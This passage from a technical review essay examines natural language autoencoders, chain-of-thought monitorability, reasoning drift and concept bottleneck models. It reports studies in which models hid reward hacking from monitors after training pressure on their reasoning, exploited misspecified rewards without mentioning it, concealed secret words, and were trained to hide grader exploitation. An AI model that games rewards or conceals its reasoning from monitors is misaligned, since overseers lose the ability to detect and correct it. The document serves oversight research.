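For every activation, the new NLA then gives

R′(W′(h)) = R(σ⁻¹(σ(W(h)))) = R(W(h)).

The rebuilt activations are identical, so FVE is too. But "even numbers are rewarded" in the old explanation becomes "even numbers are penalised" in the new one, and anyone who reads it as English will believe the opposite of the truth. This works for any starting NLA, so even a very high FVE can't rule it out. If σ scrambled all possible texts at random, FVE would still be the same, but the explanations would be useless to people.

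The proof shows that such NLAs exist, but not that training tends to produce them. The warm start trains the writer to use ordinary English, and the penalty on drift helps keep it doing so. Denamganaï accepts that among the NLAs people train, those with a higher FVE might also be easier to understand.

The paraphrase and translation tests would not catch every relabelling. Suppose the writer and rebuilder had swapped the *meanings* of reward and penalty, so that the rebuilder treated "penalised", "punished" and the French "pénalisé" all as signs of a reward. Paraphrasing or translating the explanation would then not make the reconstruction worse, and the NLA would pass. Finding this kind of code requires comparing the explanations with independently established facts.

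Michael Zhang and Alex Turner came close to demonstrating this in practice, in a study that Denamganaï describes. They trained one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B with a normal warm start and another whose warm start used implausible descriptions. The two ended training with almost the same FVE, 0.70 and 0.68, but a language model judged 7.6% of the normal NLA's claims to be plausible, compared with 0.7% of the other's. The normal NLA's share had been 21% just after the warm start. It's uncertain how well the judge recognises plausible claims, so the comparison between the two NLAs is more informative than either figure alone. The result shows that training for reconstruction doesn't remove descriptions that mislead people, although the implausible NLA isn't an exact relabelling of the normal one.

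### Can a reader tell a true account from a false one?

FVE can't settle this, so Denamganaï tested it directly. He took about 95 real conversations for each of the two target models and had a language model write short, true accounts of each one. The same model then changed one or two claims in each account to produce up to eight false versions. For example, when a user was writing a "reality-shifting" adventure, a false account called it "time-traveling". A reader then had to pick out the true account using only the NLA's explanation of one activation from near the end of the conversation.

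The score is the share of false accounts that the reader ranks below the true one. A reader might do better than chance just because edited sentences sound slightly off, so he also scored each reader with an explanation from the wrong conversation. The *gain* is the part of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the right explanation covers:

gain = (score − score with the wrong explanation) / (1 − score with the wrong explanation).

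A language model acting as judge scored 0.615 with the right explanations for Qwen and 0.563 with the wrong ones. The gain of 0.052 is 12% of the 0.437 between the lower score and a perfect score of 1.

He also ran an easier test, in which the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations. The table shows the gains for Qwen.

| Reader | Picks the right conversation | Picks the true account | Same, with the true account reworded |
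|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reading the conversation itself | 95% | 99.7% | 92% |
| Judge reading the explanation | 73% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Rebuilder comparing each account with the explanation | 58% | 18% | 2% |
| Linear probe on the activation | 74% | 17% | 5% |

The explanations are good enough to show which conversation the activation came from, with gains of 58–74% for readers of the explanation or the activation, but they give little help in rejecting a false account of it. The judge did better with Gemma's explanations, gaining about 25%, but this was only a quarter of what it gained from the conversation. When Denamganaï planted a made-up word in both the explanation and the true account, the judge picked the true account almost every time, which shows that it was using the text.

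We might expect this from the training. The rebuilder has to produce something close to one activation, and it can mostly do so from the gist of the conversation. Nothing in the process requires the writer to include the detail that would rule out a similar but false account.

It would be wrong to blame the sentences for the whole loss, though. The linear probe did no better than the readers of the explanation at picking out the true account, which suggests that a single activation doesn't hold the details in an easily readable form. The near-perfect result from the conversation is also partly built in, because Denamganaï kept only those false accounts that another model could reject by reading it. And in principle the conversation must win this contest. For a fact Y that the conversation T settles, the explanation Z can't contain more information than the activation h it describes, and h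 can't contain more than T:

I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;h) ≤ I(Y;T).

An NLA would be most valuable for facts that the conversation doesn't settle, such as why the model gave a particular answer.

### The hint that the text never mentions

Denamganaï used multiple-choice questions with a hint. In one example, Qwen chose B when it saw the question alone but switched to D when the prompt added that a Stanford professor favoured D, so the hint caused the answer. When the professor favoured B instead, Qwen stayed with B. In both hinted runs, the model gave the answer the professor favoured. Only the run without a hint, which no reader sees, shows whether the hint changed the answer.

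A linear probe on the activation just before the answer could often tell the two situations apart. It scored 0.72–0.73 for Qwen and 0.76–0.87 for Gemma, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. He also tested the probe on questions that Qwen got wrong with or without the hint, because a reader who knew the right answers could otherwise score well by assuming that any hint towards a wrong option had caused the answer. The probe scored 0.84 on these questions, though there were only 14.

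Yet none of Qwen's 465 explanations or Gemma's 630 explanations at that point mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and the fact that an answer was due. Reading the explanations improved judgments of whether the hint had mattered by at most 8%.

The missing information is easy to put into plain English, as in "The professor's opinion changed the answer." At the last token of the hint, the explanations did describe the hint's content, but equally often whether or not the hint went on to change the answer. So putting activations into sentences can lose features that people could easily describe, as well as any that they couldn't, and we can't conclude that a feature has no word because an explanation leaves it out. The hint's influence was probably left out because it makes up a small part of the variation between activations, and the writer gains little by mentioning it.

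There are some reasons for caution. Denamganaï chose the position where the probe worked best out of nine he tried with Qwen, which may inflate the probe's score for that model. The probe may also respond to something that only correlates with being swayed, such as low confidence in the answer. And an NLA that reads one activation at one layer may miss information in neighbouring activations. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, extended the method to several layers and positions, and got better results on a set of tests that includes recognising when a hint has misled a model. They also found that all their results improved early in training, but some got worse when training continued for a long time.

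### Do descriptions add anything to the input?

An alternative to the NLA is the *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. It is trained on questions with known answers, such as questions about an instruction given to the target model but not to the oracle. A researcher can then ask it directly whether the target model thinks it is being tested, but the question itself suggests an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple changes in wording shifted their oracles' scores by up to ten points, and that the oracles made up explanations with great confidence.

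Denamganaï gave Gemma's activations to a released oracle with the request "Describe this text." Its answers gave the judge a gain of 19% in picking out true accounts, somewhat less than the NLA gave, and at most 5% in the hint test. The oracle had not been trained on such a general request or on the layer used, so it might do better with specific questions. He also tried the *logit lens*, which treats the activation as if it came from the model's last layer and lists the words it would make most likely. This gave a gain of at most 7% in picking out true accounts.

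A description of a model's activations may contain nothing that one couldn't get by reading the model's input, whichever tool writes it. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2026) first raised this problem in September 2025, before NLAs existed. It examined two older methods on questions such as which currency a country uses. A reader trained to answer questions from the activations of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, was right 64% of the time, and so was an ordinary copy of Llama that saw only the input text. Success on these questions therefore doesn't show whether the reader has learned anything from inside the model.

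They then taught a target model facts about imaginary people with invented countries, foods and games. Readers that had not learned these facts scored zero on every question when given the target model's activations. In the reverse experiment, the readers had learned the facts but the target model had not. Their answers were right 12–50% of the time, although the activations couldn't have contained them. Some would have been right by luck, since each question had at most ten possible answers. The readers were evidently reporting their own knowledge as the target model's.

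An NLA's writer starts as a copy of the target model, so it too could add its own knowledge to a description. That might even help in an audit. Anthropic's researchers trained a version of Claude to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers and to hide that it was doing so. Without access to the training data, an AI auditor with an NLA worked out this hidden motive in 12–15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for auditors with other tools. The writer was a copy of the misaligned model, so it may have drawn on its own memory of the training. The finding is useful either way, because the auditor wanted to know what the model had learned.

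Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, offer cleaner evidence that a description can contain information that isn't in the input. They used models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's activation on the same prompt and had an NLA's writer describe the difference. For most of the fine-tuned models, the description contained the secret word. The most informative positions came before the user's question, where the text is the same for every prompt. The word wasn't in the input, and the NLAs had been trained only on the original models, so the word must have come from the activations.

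### Training the model instead of the reader

Dingeto concludes from his audit that improving the writer and rebuilder won't be enough. When he rewarded a writer for claims that the rebuilder depended on, it merged and repackaged its sentences to raise the score, and its individual claims were no better supported. He proposes changing the target model, so that chosen information is easy to find in its activations. During training, small linear classifiers try to read this information from one layer, and the model learns to minimise

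error in predicting text + w × error of the classifiers,

where w sets how much the classifiers count. In the toy stories, new NLAs trained on such a model stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared.

The method worked less well on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text. Dingeto chose 64 words and trained the model to track which of them had appeared recently. Freshly trained probes could then detect the words with a score of 0.97–0.99, compared with 0.77–0.80 in an ordinary model, and the effect on the model's predictions was too small to distinguish from zero. But when a new NLA named one of these words in its explanations, it was right only about 45% of the time, compared with 6% for an ordinary model. Using larger rebuilders or directly rewarding true claims didn't solve the problem. Since the probes could detect the words,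 the problem lay in turning the activation into text.

He therefore suggests letting the writer propose claims and a probe check them. When he edited explanations to include false words chosen to keep the reconstruction score as high as possible, the score barely changed. The probe still separated true words from false ones at 0.95 on the specially trained model, but it did no better than guessing on the ordinary model.

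The protection covers only words chosen in advance. For other words, the specially trained model was no easier to check than the ordinary one. The recorded information may also have little effect on the model's behavior, because altering it hardly changed the output. A feature without a name would need at least a label for what it predicts, and that label would not describe the pattern behind it.

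## What happens when training acts on a model's written reasoning?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A monitor can read this text, often called a *chain of thought*, in plain language. The text resembles a concept bottleneck but is much looser, because the model chooses its own words and its answer depends on the prompt as well as on the text. The model can also compute a good deal in its activations without writing it down, so it doesn't have to mention every cause of its answer. For example, activation readers found signs that Claude suspected it was being tested when it hadn't written that it did.

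### How much can the text tell a monitor?

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, answer this with mutual information. Let X be the prompt, Z the written reasoning, O the model's output, and Y some property of the output that the monitor cares about, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. An ideal monitor that reads only the prompt can guess Y with a certain accuracy. The *uplift*, δ, is how much more accurate an ideal monitor becomes when it also reads the reasoning, and it satisfies

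0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2·I(Y;Z|X)),

with the information in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the reasoning adds nothing about Y to what the prompt already reveals, the uplift is zero. If it adds 0.02 nats, the uplift can be at most 20 percentage points. The true uplift may be much smaller, because some information changes a monitor's confidence without ever changing its best guess, like the feather texture in the earlier example.

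The reasoning can also reveal a lot about the output and nothing about Y. Because Y depends only on the output and the prompt,

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X).

Suppose the text discusses which sorting method a program will use, and that choice has no bearing on whether the program cheats. The text then gives information about the output, but all that information is in the second term, so it doesn't help a monitor that looks for cheating.

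Real monitors do worse than ideal ones for two reasons, which Anwar and colleagues call the *information gap* and *elicitation error*. A monitor may lack information about how this particular model's text relates to its output, or it may misjudge the property even when it can predict the output. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for current models. For features without words, the information gap is the bigger worry, since the text could hold information that only the model can use. In principle, using the model as its own monitor closes that gap, but a person would still have to trust the result.

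### Penalties on the reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally acted on the model's written reasoning. Taking a shortcut, also known as *reward hacking*, means scoring well without doing the task as intended. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

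Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Signs of hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26% during training. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions.

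The 61% drop is in how often hacking-related terms appeared, and the number of shortcuts the model openly mentioned may have fallen much less. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silently, and that the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26% as the signs of hacking. It would then take 126 at the end, about 46 of them silently and 80 openly. Openly mentioned shortcuts would have fallen by about 10%, from 89 to 80. Most shortcuts would still be visible to a reader, but the number of silent ones would have roughly quadrupled. The terms may have fallen more than the mentions because the model wrote about its shortcuts more briefly, or stopped discussing ones that it didn't take.

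In 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found that when training penalises a model for what a monitor sees in its reasoning, the model can keep misbehaving while its reasoning no longer reveals it. Anwar and colleagues saw the same outcome with a small model, Qwen 7B. They trained it on hard maths problems with a faulty grader that accepted any negative number as correct, and also rewarded it for reasoning that satisfied a monitor. The model learned to exploit the fault while writing reasoning that looked genuine.

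Training pressure on a model's written reasoning doesn't always have a measurable effect. OpenAI reported in 2026 that it had accidentally shown graders the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear reduction in how well monitors could use the reasoning, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure would make the reasoning less useful to monitors.

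Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. The graders' scores barely changed when they could see the reasoning, so the pressure on it was probably weak. But the review points out that a rare change could escape notice. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. If the model had mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of those, and the grader had lowered the score only in those cases, the pressure would have affected 15 in every million training attempts. The model might have learned to leave out such remarks while its overall monitoring score stayed the same. The reviewer puts the chance of something like this at perhaps 3%.

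The Google and OpenAI results may differ because of how strongly the training pressure on the written reasoning conflicted with the reward for the output. Google's model could earn reward both by taking a shortcut and by not discussing it. There is little such conflict when the grade barely depends on the reasoning.

We can learn only a little from these cases about features that have no word, because a shortcut has a name and can be described in plain English, as in "The program passes the tests without solving the problem". The penalty could act on the model's reasoning only because something in the text was recognisable as talk of shortcuts. A feature that nobody can describe wouldn't trigger such a penalty. The cases do show that a cause can affect the answer without appearing in the text. In the terms used for concept models, the penalty displaced the cause to the activations, and an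 unnamed feature could also affect the answer that way.

### When nobody grades the text

This can happen without a penalty. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open models with a reward that graded only their outputs and contradicted the task in the prompt. They also trained a control version of each model with the correct reward, then had a monitor read the reasoning of both versions.

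| Stated task | What the faulty reward favoured | Outputs that did so | Monitor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% | 0.30–0.34 |
| Score two equally good responses fairly | Preferring the one from Gemini | 93–100% | 0.01–0.04 |
| Write correct code | Passing some tests but not all | 59–67% | 0.01–0.26 |

The score multiplies the share of the misaligned model's responses that the monitor flags by the share of the control model's responses that it correctly leaves unflagged. A perfect monitor would score 1 and a coin toss 0.25, but the monitor averaged 0.17. It did worse than a coin toss because it rarely flagged anything, catching only 18% of the responses that exploited the reward. On the first task, the models sometimes reasoned about how to stay within the limit and then wrote three times as much as it allowed.

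Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that incentives can cause this. If breaking a rule earns more reward on average than following it, after subtracting penalties for getting caught, training can favour reasoning that justifies the violation even if that reasoning is never graded.

Yan and Hewitt suggest a simpler explanation, that models mainly discuss what their prompts mention. So they tried describing the real reward in the prompt. They gave a language model a sample of responses from the training run with their rewards, and asked it to describe what the reward seemed to favour. They kept the description that most increased an untrained model's reward, then trained the model with that description in its prompts. Its reasoning became much more open, with remarks such as "We need to produce buggy solution". Monitoring improved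 by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure.

So the models had left out something they could easily put into words, like the hint that never appeared in Qwen's activation descriptions. But the remedy depends on a language model describing the pattern that earns the reward. If the pattern were as hard to describe as the retinal signs of a patient's sex, the description would probably name something that merely correlates with it.

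### Rewarding informative reasoning

Other researchers reward models for informative reasoning. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) gives the highest reward when something in the prompt influences the model and the model openly cites that influence in its reasoning. The monitor has to recognise the influence in the text, so this method can't reward a model for disclosing a feature the monitor can't identify.

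*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) tries to preserve information about the output in general, without choosing in advance what a monitor should look for. Anwar and colleagues do this by rewarding I(O;Z|X). For each prompt, the model writes 16 pieces of reasoning, and they estimate the information in one of them as

log π(o|z,x) − log [ average over the 16 texts of π(o|z_k,x) ],

where π(o|z,x) is the probability that the model gives output o after prompt x and reasoning z. If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning but 0.2 on average across all 16 texts, the estimate is log₂ 4, or two bits. The model earns more when its output depends on what it wrote. In the faulty maths task, this reward reduced hacking and made the reasoning more transparent, even though the monitor was still part of the training.

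This approach needs no labels, so it could in principle bring unlisted causes into the text. But the formula uses the model's own probabilities, so a strange phrase that only the model can use would get as much reward as a clear sentence. Anwar and colleagues report that the reasoning stayed highly legible in their tests, so the reward doesn't seem to have encouraged such phrases there.

### Do ordinary words change their meaning?

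Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does not constrain the wording of the reasoning. In one example from *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026), a trained model treats the cost of a dog as if it meant the cost of grooming the dog. The words are familiar, but someone who reads them in their usual sense will misunderstand the calculation.

They define a model's *language drift* by comparing it with human writing:

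LD(π) = average over prompts x of KL( P(·|x) ‖ π(·|x) ).

P is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write, π is the model's distribution, and KL measures how badly π predicts P. Rewarding correct answers provably puts no upper limit on drift, since the reward stays the same whatever the reasoning looks like. Training a model to imitate a fixed set of texts does set a limit.

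A further theorem is that limiting drift always limits the highest reward the model can reach. Sullivan and Koller take this to mean that readable reasoning may be impossible to keep without losing performance. But their definition of drift covers the answers as well as the reasoning. If people answer a question correctly 70% of the time and a model does so 99.9% of the time, the model's drift is at least 1.46 nats, even if it reasons in perfect English. If its error rate falls to one in a million, that minimum rises to 3.53 nats, and it grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the divergence can come entirely from the answers, but they argue that if a model gave correct answers after flawed human reasoning, the meaning of that reasoning would have changed. A model could also write better reasoning in ordinary words, so the theorem doesn't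 show that accuracy requires strange language.

Their experiments are more informative. They trained three small models on school maths problems, using imitation in some runs and rewards for correct answers in others. Other language models then read part of the reasoning, without the question, and guessed the trained model's answer. The table shows the area between the two legibility curves, which is negative where the reward-trained model was harder to follow. "Sibling runs" are copies of the same model given the same kind of training with a different random seed.

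| Model | Accuracy with rewards | Accuracy with imitation | Legibility to other models | Legibility to sibling runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and most of its improvement came from learning to stop once it had answered. Llama and Gemma had to learn something new, and their reasoning became harder to follow, even for sibling models. Sullivan and Koller conclude that reasoning drifts when a model has to discover new behaviour, and that each run drifts in its own direction.

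This is a plausible explanation of three results, all from one dataset. The test also measures how easily a reader can predict the answer, which may get worse because the reasoning skips steps, without any word changing its meaning. And there is no sign that drift made these models more accurate, since the two that drifted did worse than their imitation-trained versions. (The difference in legibility remained when Sullivan and Koller compared versions of similar accuracy.)

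Some earlier work summarised by Sullivan and Koller suggests that strange text can be useful to a model. In 2025, Jose found that leading reasoning models sometimes wrote passages that made no sense to people, and that removing these passages considerably reduced performance. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and penalising this made the text more readable but the model less accurate. The DeepSeek result has little to do with unnamed features, because the mixed text was still in human words. Jose's result is more relevant, but the passages might be a private shorthand for ordinary steps, or they might help only by letting the model do more computation before it answers.

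Even obvious drift can be easy to translate. Sullivan and Koller quote "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land," a sentence in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, which means that only owners can merge. To show that a drifted word expresses something people have no word for, we would need a case where a careful translation loses information that the model uses. Neither the dog example nor the merge example is such a case. Researchers could also describe the effect of machine-only synonyms such as "lack" once they had tested it.

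For now, severe drift doesn't seem to be typical of models in use. OpenAI describes current models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor.

### Reasoning without ordinary words

Some models do part of their reasoning without human words. In *Thinking Without Words* (2026), a model reasons in reserved tokens that have no meaning before training. Training leads the model to use one token much more often than the rest and others hardly at all. The frequencies follow a power law, as word frequencies do in human languages. The paper treats this as a learned "reasoning language", but a power law is weak evidence of meaning, because randomly typed text produces one too.

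A model can also reason without writing tokens. In 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced Coconut, which feeds a model's last activation back in as its next input instead of turning it into a word. They tested it on GPT-2, a small and by then old model. On school maths problems, Coconut was right 34.1% of the time, compared with 42.9% for written reasoning and 16.5% for no reasoning. On a test of logical planning, it scored 97.0%, against 77.5% for written reasoning.

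The gain on planning shows that writing every step in words can reduce accuracy, at least for a small model. It doesn't show that the activations held concepts people lack. Hao and colleagues think one activation can represent several possible next steps, while a written sentence commits the model to one. Each of those steps can be described in ordinary words, so the advantage may come from how much an activation can hold at once.

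### Do hard tasks force useful content into the text?

One reason for optimism is that a model has to write down its intermediate steps when a task is too hard to solve in its activations alone, and a monitor can read those steps. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that written reasoning tends to be faithful on tasks that require it. Coconut's maths results give this view some support, because written reasoning was still the most accurate method in them.

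Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* distinguishes a model's *propensity* to write down its thinking from its *necessity* to do so. Anthropic had accidentally exposed the reasoning to the reward in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research thinks this exposure mostly affects propensity, so the model stops writing things it never needed to write but doesn't get much better at hard reasoning in its activations. If so, a complicated plan should remain visible in the written reasoning even after remarks about the model's motives have disappeared.

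But many of the causes in this section are simple. A model can exceed a word limit or prefer Gemini's answers without writing out any steps, so it doesn't have to mention these causes even when the main task is difficult. It could just as easily leave out a feature that it detects in a single pass, like a texture in a photograph.

A task that requires written steps at first may also stop requiring them once the model has learned it. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) trained models on code, maths and logic, and found that after training they performed as well with the reasoning removed.

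Anwar and colleagues call their evidence on the reply mixed. If a model needs its reasoning to solve a task, then I(O;Z|X) must be above zero, but that information may be unrelated to what the monitor is checking for, or in a form the monitor can't read. A hard task can therefore make a model put information in its text without making it use words that people understand. The passages that Jose removed were apparently both necessary and unintelligible, and the drift that Sullivan and Koller measured appeared in the models that found the task hardest.

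## How can one tell whether a feature was removed, hidden or moved?

Google's model kept taking shortcuts after it had largely stopped writing about them. A useful feature that is missing from a list of concepts or a description may likewise still affect the prediction by a route that people don't see, or it may no longer affect it at all.

### Dividing up the unnamed signal

Take a model that computes concept scores Ĉ and a residual channel Z from the input X. To divide up the signal outside the vocabulary, I(Y;X|C), imagine showing someone who already knows the true concepts C the model's scores, then the contents of the residual channel, and finally the whole input. Their uncertainty about the answer Y falls from H(Y|C) to H(Y|C,Ĉ), then to H(Y|C,Ĉ,Z), and ends at H(Y|C,X). (The last expression can leave out Ĉ and Z because the model computes both from X.) The three falls add up to the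 total:

I(Y;X|C) = I(Y;Ĉ|C) + I(Y;Z|C,Ĉ) + I(Y;X|C,Ĉ,Z).

The terms after the equals sign are, from left to right, the hidden, displaced and suppressed signal. The equation follows from the chain rule of mutual information, and no term can be negative. It is only a way to account for the signal, not an established metric, though parts of it are in use. The hidden term is the leakage measure of Makonnen and colleagues, and Espinosa Zarlenga compares the useful information in a model's remainder with the equation's total.

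In the earlier example of two bird species, a striped back (C) is on the list of concepts and a feather texture (U) isn't. The probability of the first species is 0.95 with both features, 0.25 with only stripes, 0.75 with only the texture and 0.05 with neither. Knowing whether the back is striped leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty about the species, and knowing about both features leaves 0.55. The difference of 0.42 bits is the signal outside the vocabulary. The table assumes that the model always detects stripes correctly.

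| What reaches the final layer | Hidden | Displaced | Suppressed | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard score for stripes | 0 | 0 | 0.42 | 60% |
| Hard score, and a residual equal to U | 0 | 0.42 | 0 | 85% |
| Soft score that also encodes U | 0.42 | 0 | 0 | 85% |
| Soft score with a copy of U that is wrong 20% of the time | 0.14 | 0 | 0.28 | 71% |
| The same soft score, and a residual equal to U | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0 | 85% |

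The 0.14 comes from the probability that a bird belongs to the first species, given its score and whether it has stripes. For a striped bird whose score indicates that the texture is present, this probability is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.81, because the score is right 80% of the time. For the other three combinations of stripes and indicated texture, it is 0.39, 0.61 and 0.19. The average uncertainty is then 0.83 bits, 0.14 less than with stripes alone.

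Three of these models reach 85%, although they carry the texture in different ways, so accuracy alone can't tell us where the signal went.

### What changes when the question is about behaviour

Someone overseeing a model usually wants to know why it gave its answer, so for oversight Y should be the model's behaviour instead of the true species. This can change the numbers a lot. If the model knows about the texture, its best guess is the first species whenever the texture is present, with or without stripes, so its answer always matches U. The texture carries only 0.42 bits about the species beyond the stripes, but a full bit about the model's answer. The stripes carry no information about that answer, even when they are scored with perfect accuracy.

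When Y is the output of a model that uses only Ĉ and Z, the suppressed term is zero, because information that never reached the final layer can't have affected the output. The hidden term also becomes broader, because it includes ordinary mistakes that a person could correct. If the model mistakes a plain back for a striped one and answers accordingly, its score explains the answer better than the true concept does, so the mistake counts as hidden signal.

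### Estimating the three parts

One could estimate the hidden, displaced and suppressed terms by extending the two-classifier method of Makonnen and colleagues to four classifiers that all predict Y. The first uses the true concepts, the second adds the scores, the third also adds the residual, and the fourth uses the concepts and the whole input. Each classifier's loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the right answer. The drop in loss from the first classifier to the second estimates the hidden term, the drop from the second to the third estimates the displaced term, and the drop from the third to the fourth estimates the suppressed term. With the 20% error in the example, ideal classifiers would have losses of 0.97, 0.83, 0.83 and 0.55.

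With real classifiers, the suppressed signal can appear to be negative, because a photograph is harder to learn from than a short list of scores and the classifier that sees the whole input may do worst. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, found that existing purpose-built estimators could also violate basic rules, including that processing data can't add information and that independent amounts of information add up. A split whose parts must sum to a total is especially vulnerable to such errors. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, tested several kinds of estimator on data with known answers, some of it made from real images. No estimator was best in every test, and they identify the number of samples needed as a barrier, since it can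 grow exponentially with the amount of information.

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that no estimator can guarantee a meaningful lower bound on mutual information when the true value is large, such as hundreds of bits. This limit matters less for bird species than for a language model's whole response, because a choice among 200 species holds at most 7.6 bits. The paper recommends estimating two entropies and subtracting them, much as the four classifiers do, but warns that the difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

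### Two copies of the same feature

The order of the terms also affects the split. Suppose the soft score and the residual both contain an exact copy of the texture. All 0.42 bits are then hidden if we count the score first, or displaced if we count the residual first. Neither answer is wrong, because under the equation shared information counts toward whichever part comes first.

The opposite can happen when the two parts are useful only together. Suppose the score also encodes whether the bird faces left, which half the birds do at random, and the residual is on when the bird either faces left or has the texture, but not both. Neither the score nor the residual reveals the texture by itself, but together they do, so the 0.42 bits are credited to whichever part we count last.

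*On the Structure of Information* (2024) describes this path dependence as a general feature of such decompositions. Giving shared information its own category doesn't fully solve the problem, because researchers then have to choose how to define what two sources share. *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known* (2026) compares two ways of doing this when a third source is already known, and finds that they agree only if the measure of shared information satisfies a further condition. Calculating the split in both orders is a simpler precaution. The suppressed term doesn't change, because it comes last in both orders.

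Duplicates also make it risky to run tests one at a time. If we remove the residual and retrain the final layer, accuracy stays at 85% because the score still contains the texture. The same happens if we make the score hard instead, since the residual still contains the texture. Accuracy falls to 60% only when we do both at once.

### Reading the tests

Most of the practical tests don't measure bits. They change one part of the system and check whether its performance changes.

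| Test | If the result changes | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the residual | The model used the channel, for unnamed features or for combinations of named ones | The channel didn't decide the answers, though it may have affected confidence |
| Make the scores hard | The soft scores carried hidden signal, or honest uncertainty about the concepts | Soft scores added little, or the residual holds another copy |
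| Swap in meaningless words | The words' meaning probably mattered | The scores can carry the signal whatever the words mean |
| Paraphrase the text | The exact wording carried information, or the paraphrase lost ordinary content | A code in the exact wording is unlikely, but the words' meanings may still be swapped |
| Use a reader not trained with the writer | The writer and its usual reader share a code, or the new reader is weaker | The text works without joint training, though people may still misread it |
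| Probe before and after the bottleneck | The signal was lost on the way, or became harder to read | The signal is still present, whether or not the model uses it |
| Intervene on the feature | The model uses the feature, or the change disturbed something else | The model doesn't use it, or the change was incomplete |

Leaving the final layer alone after removing a part tests whether this model relies on that part, while retraining the layer tests whether the model could do without it. In the bird example, suppose a linear final layer combines a hard stripe score with a residual equal to U. Replacing the residual with its average makes the model answer from the stripes alone. Half its answers change, which gives a Sidechannel Independence Score of 0.5, and accuracy falls from 85% to 60%. But the layer is now overconfident, giving its answers a probability of 72% when 60% are right. Measured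 with these probabilities, the loss from removing the residual would be 0.47 bits, more than the 0.42 bits it carried.

How much a model relies on its residual also depends on how it was trained. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) switches off parts of the residual at random during training, and finds that a higher rate makes the model rely more on its concepts. Models with complete concept lists needed a lower rate. At a rate of 0.1, models stopped meeting the paper's standard for interpretability once about 40% of the concepts were missing.

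A good result on one test can hide a bad result on another. Skirzyński and colleagues measured task leakage, or hidden signal, in four designs. An ordinary bottleneck model scored 0.052 and two other designs about 0.1, but an energy-based model scored only 0.002. It had so little leakage because it had moved the whole prediction out of its concepts and predicted the answer from the image.

Besides making concept scores hard, one can test for hidden signal by replacing them with the concepts' reference values. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* did this for a model of the kind that Oikarinen and colleagues designed, which gets continuous concept scores from CLIP. When reference values replaced the scores for 50 of the 143 concepts, the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.7% to 77.8%, while that of a model with hard concepts rose from 86.8% to 89.3%. This suggests that the continuous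 scores held useful information that the replacement destroyed. However, the reference values also came from CLIP, not from people, and part of the drop may have occurred because the continuous model had never learned to take yes-or-no values.

The test with meaningless words measures how much signal the scores could carry, but not how much was hidden in them when the words were sensible. *Concept Flow Models* uses a linear probe on the original embedding as the upper limit, which makes the results easier to interpret. Even the paper's own design, which limits this kind of leakage, reached 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random concepts, compared with 10% for guessing.

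A separate reader matters most when the writer and reader learned together, as in Bazzani and Mossing's natural language autoencoders, because the two may share a private code. A new reader that starts from the same language model may pick up the same code, so a person or an unrelated model is a better check.

### Present but not used

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes *conditional probing*, which measures what a representation adds beyond a baseline. The named concepts could serve as the baseline here. If a probe works better after the bottleneck than before it, the information has become easier to read, but there isn't more of it.

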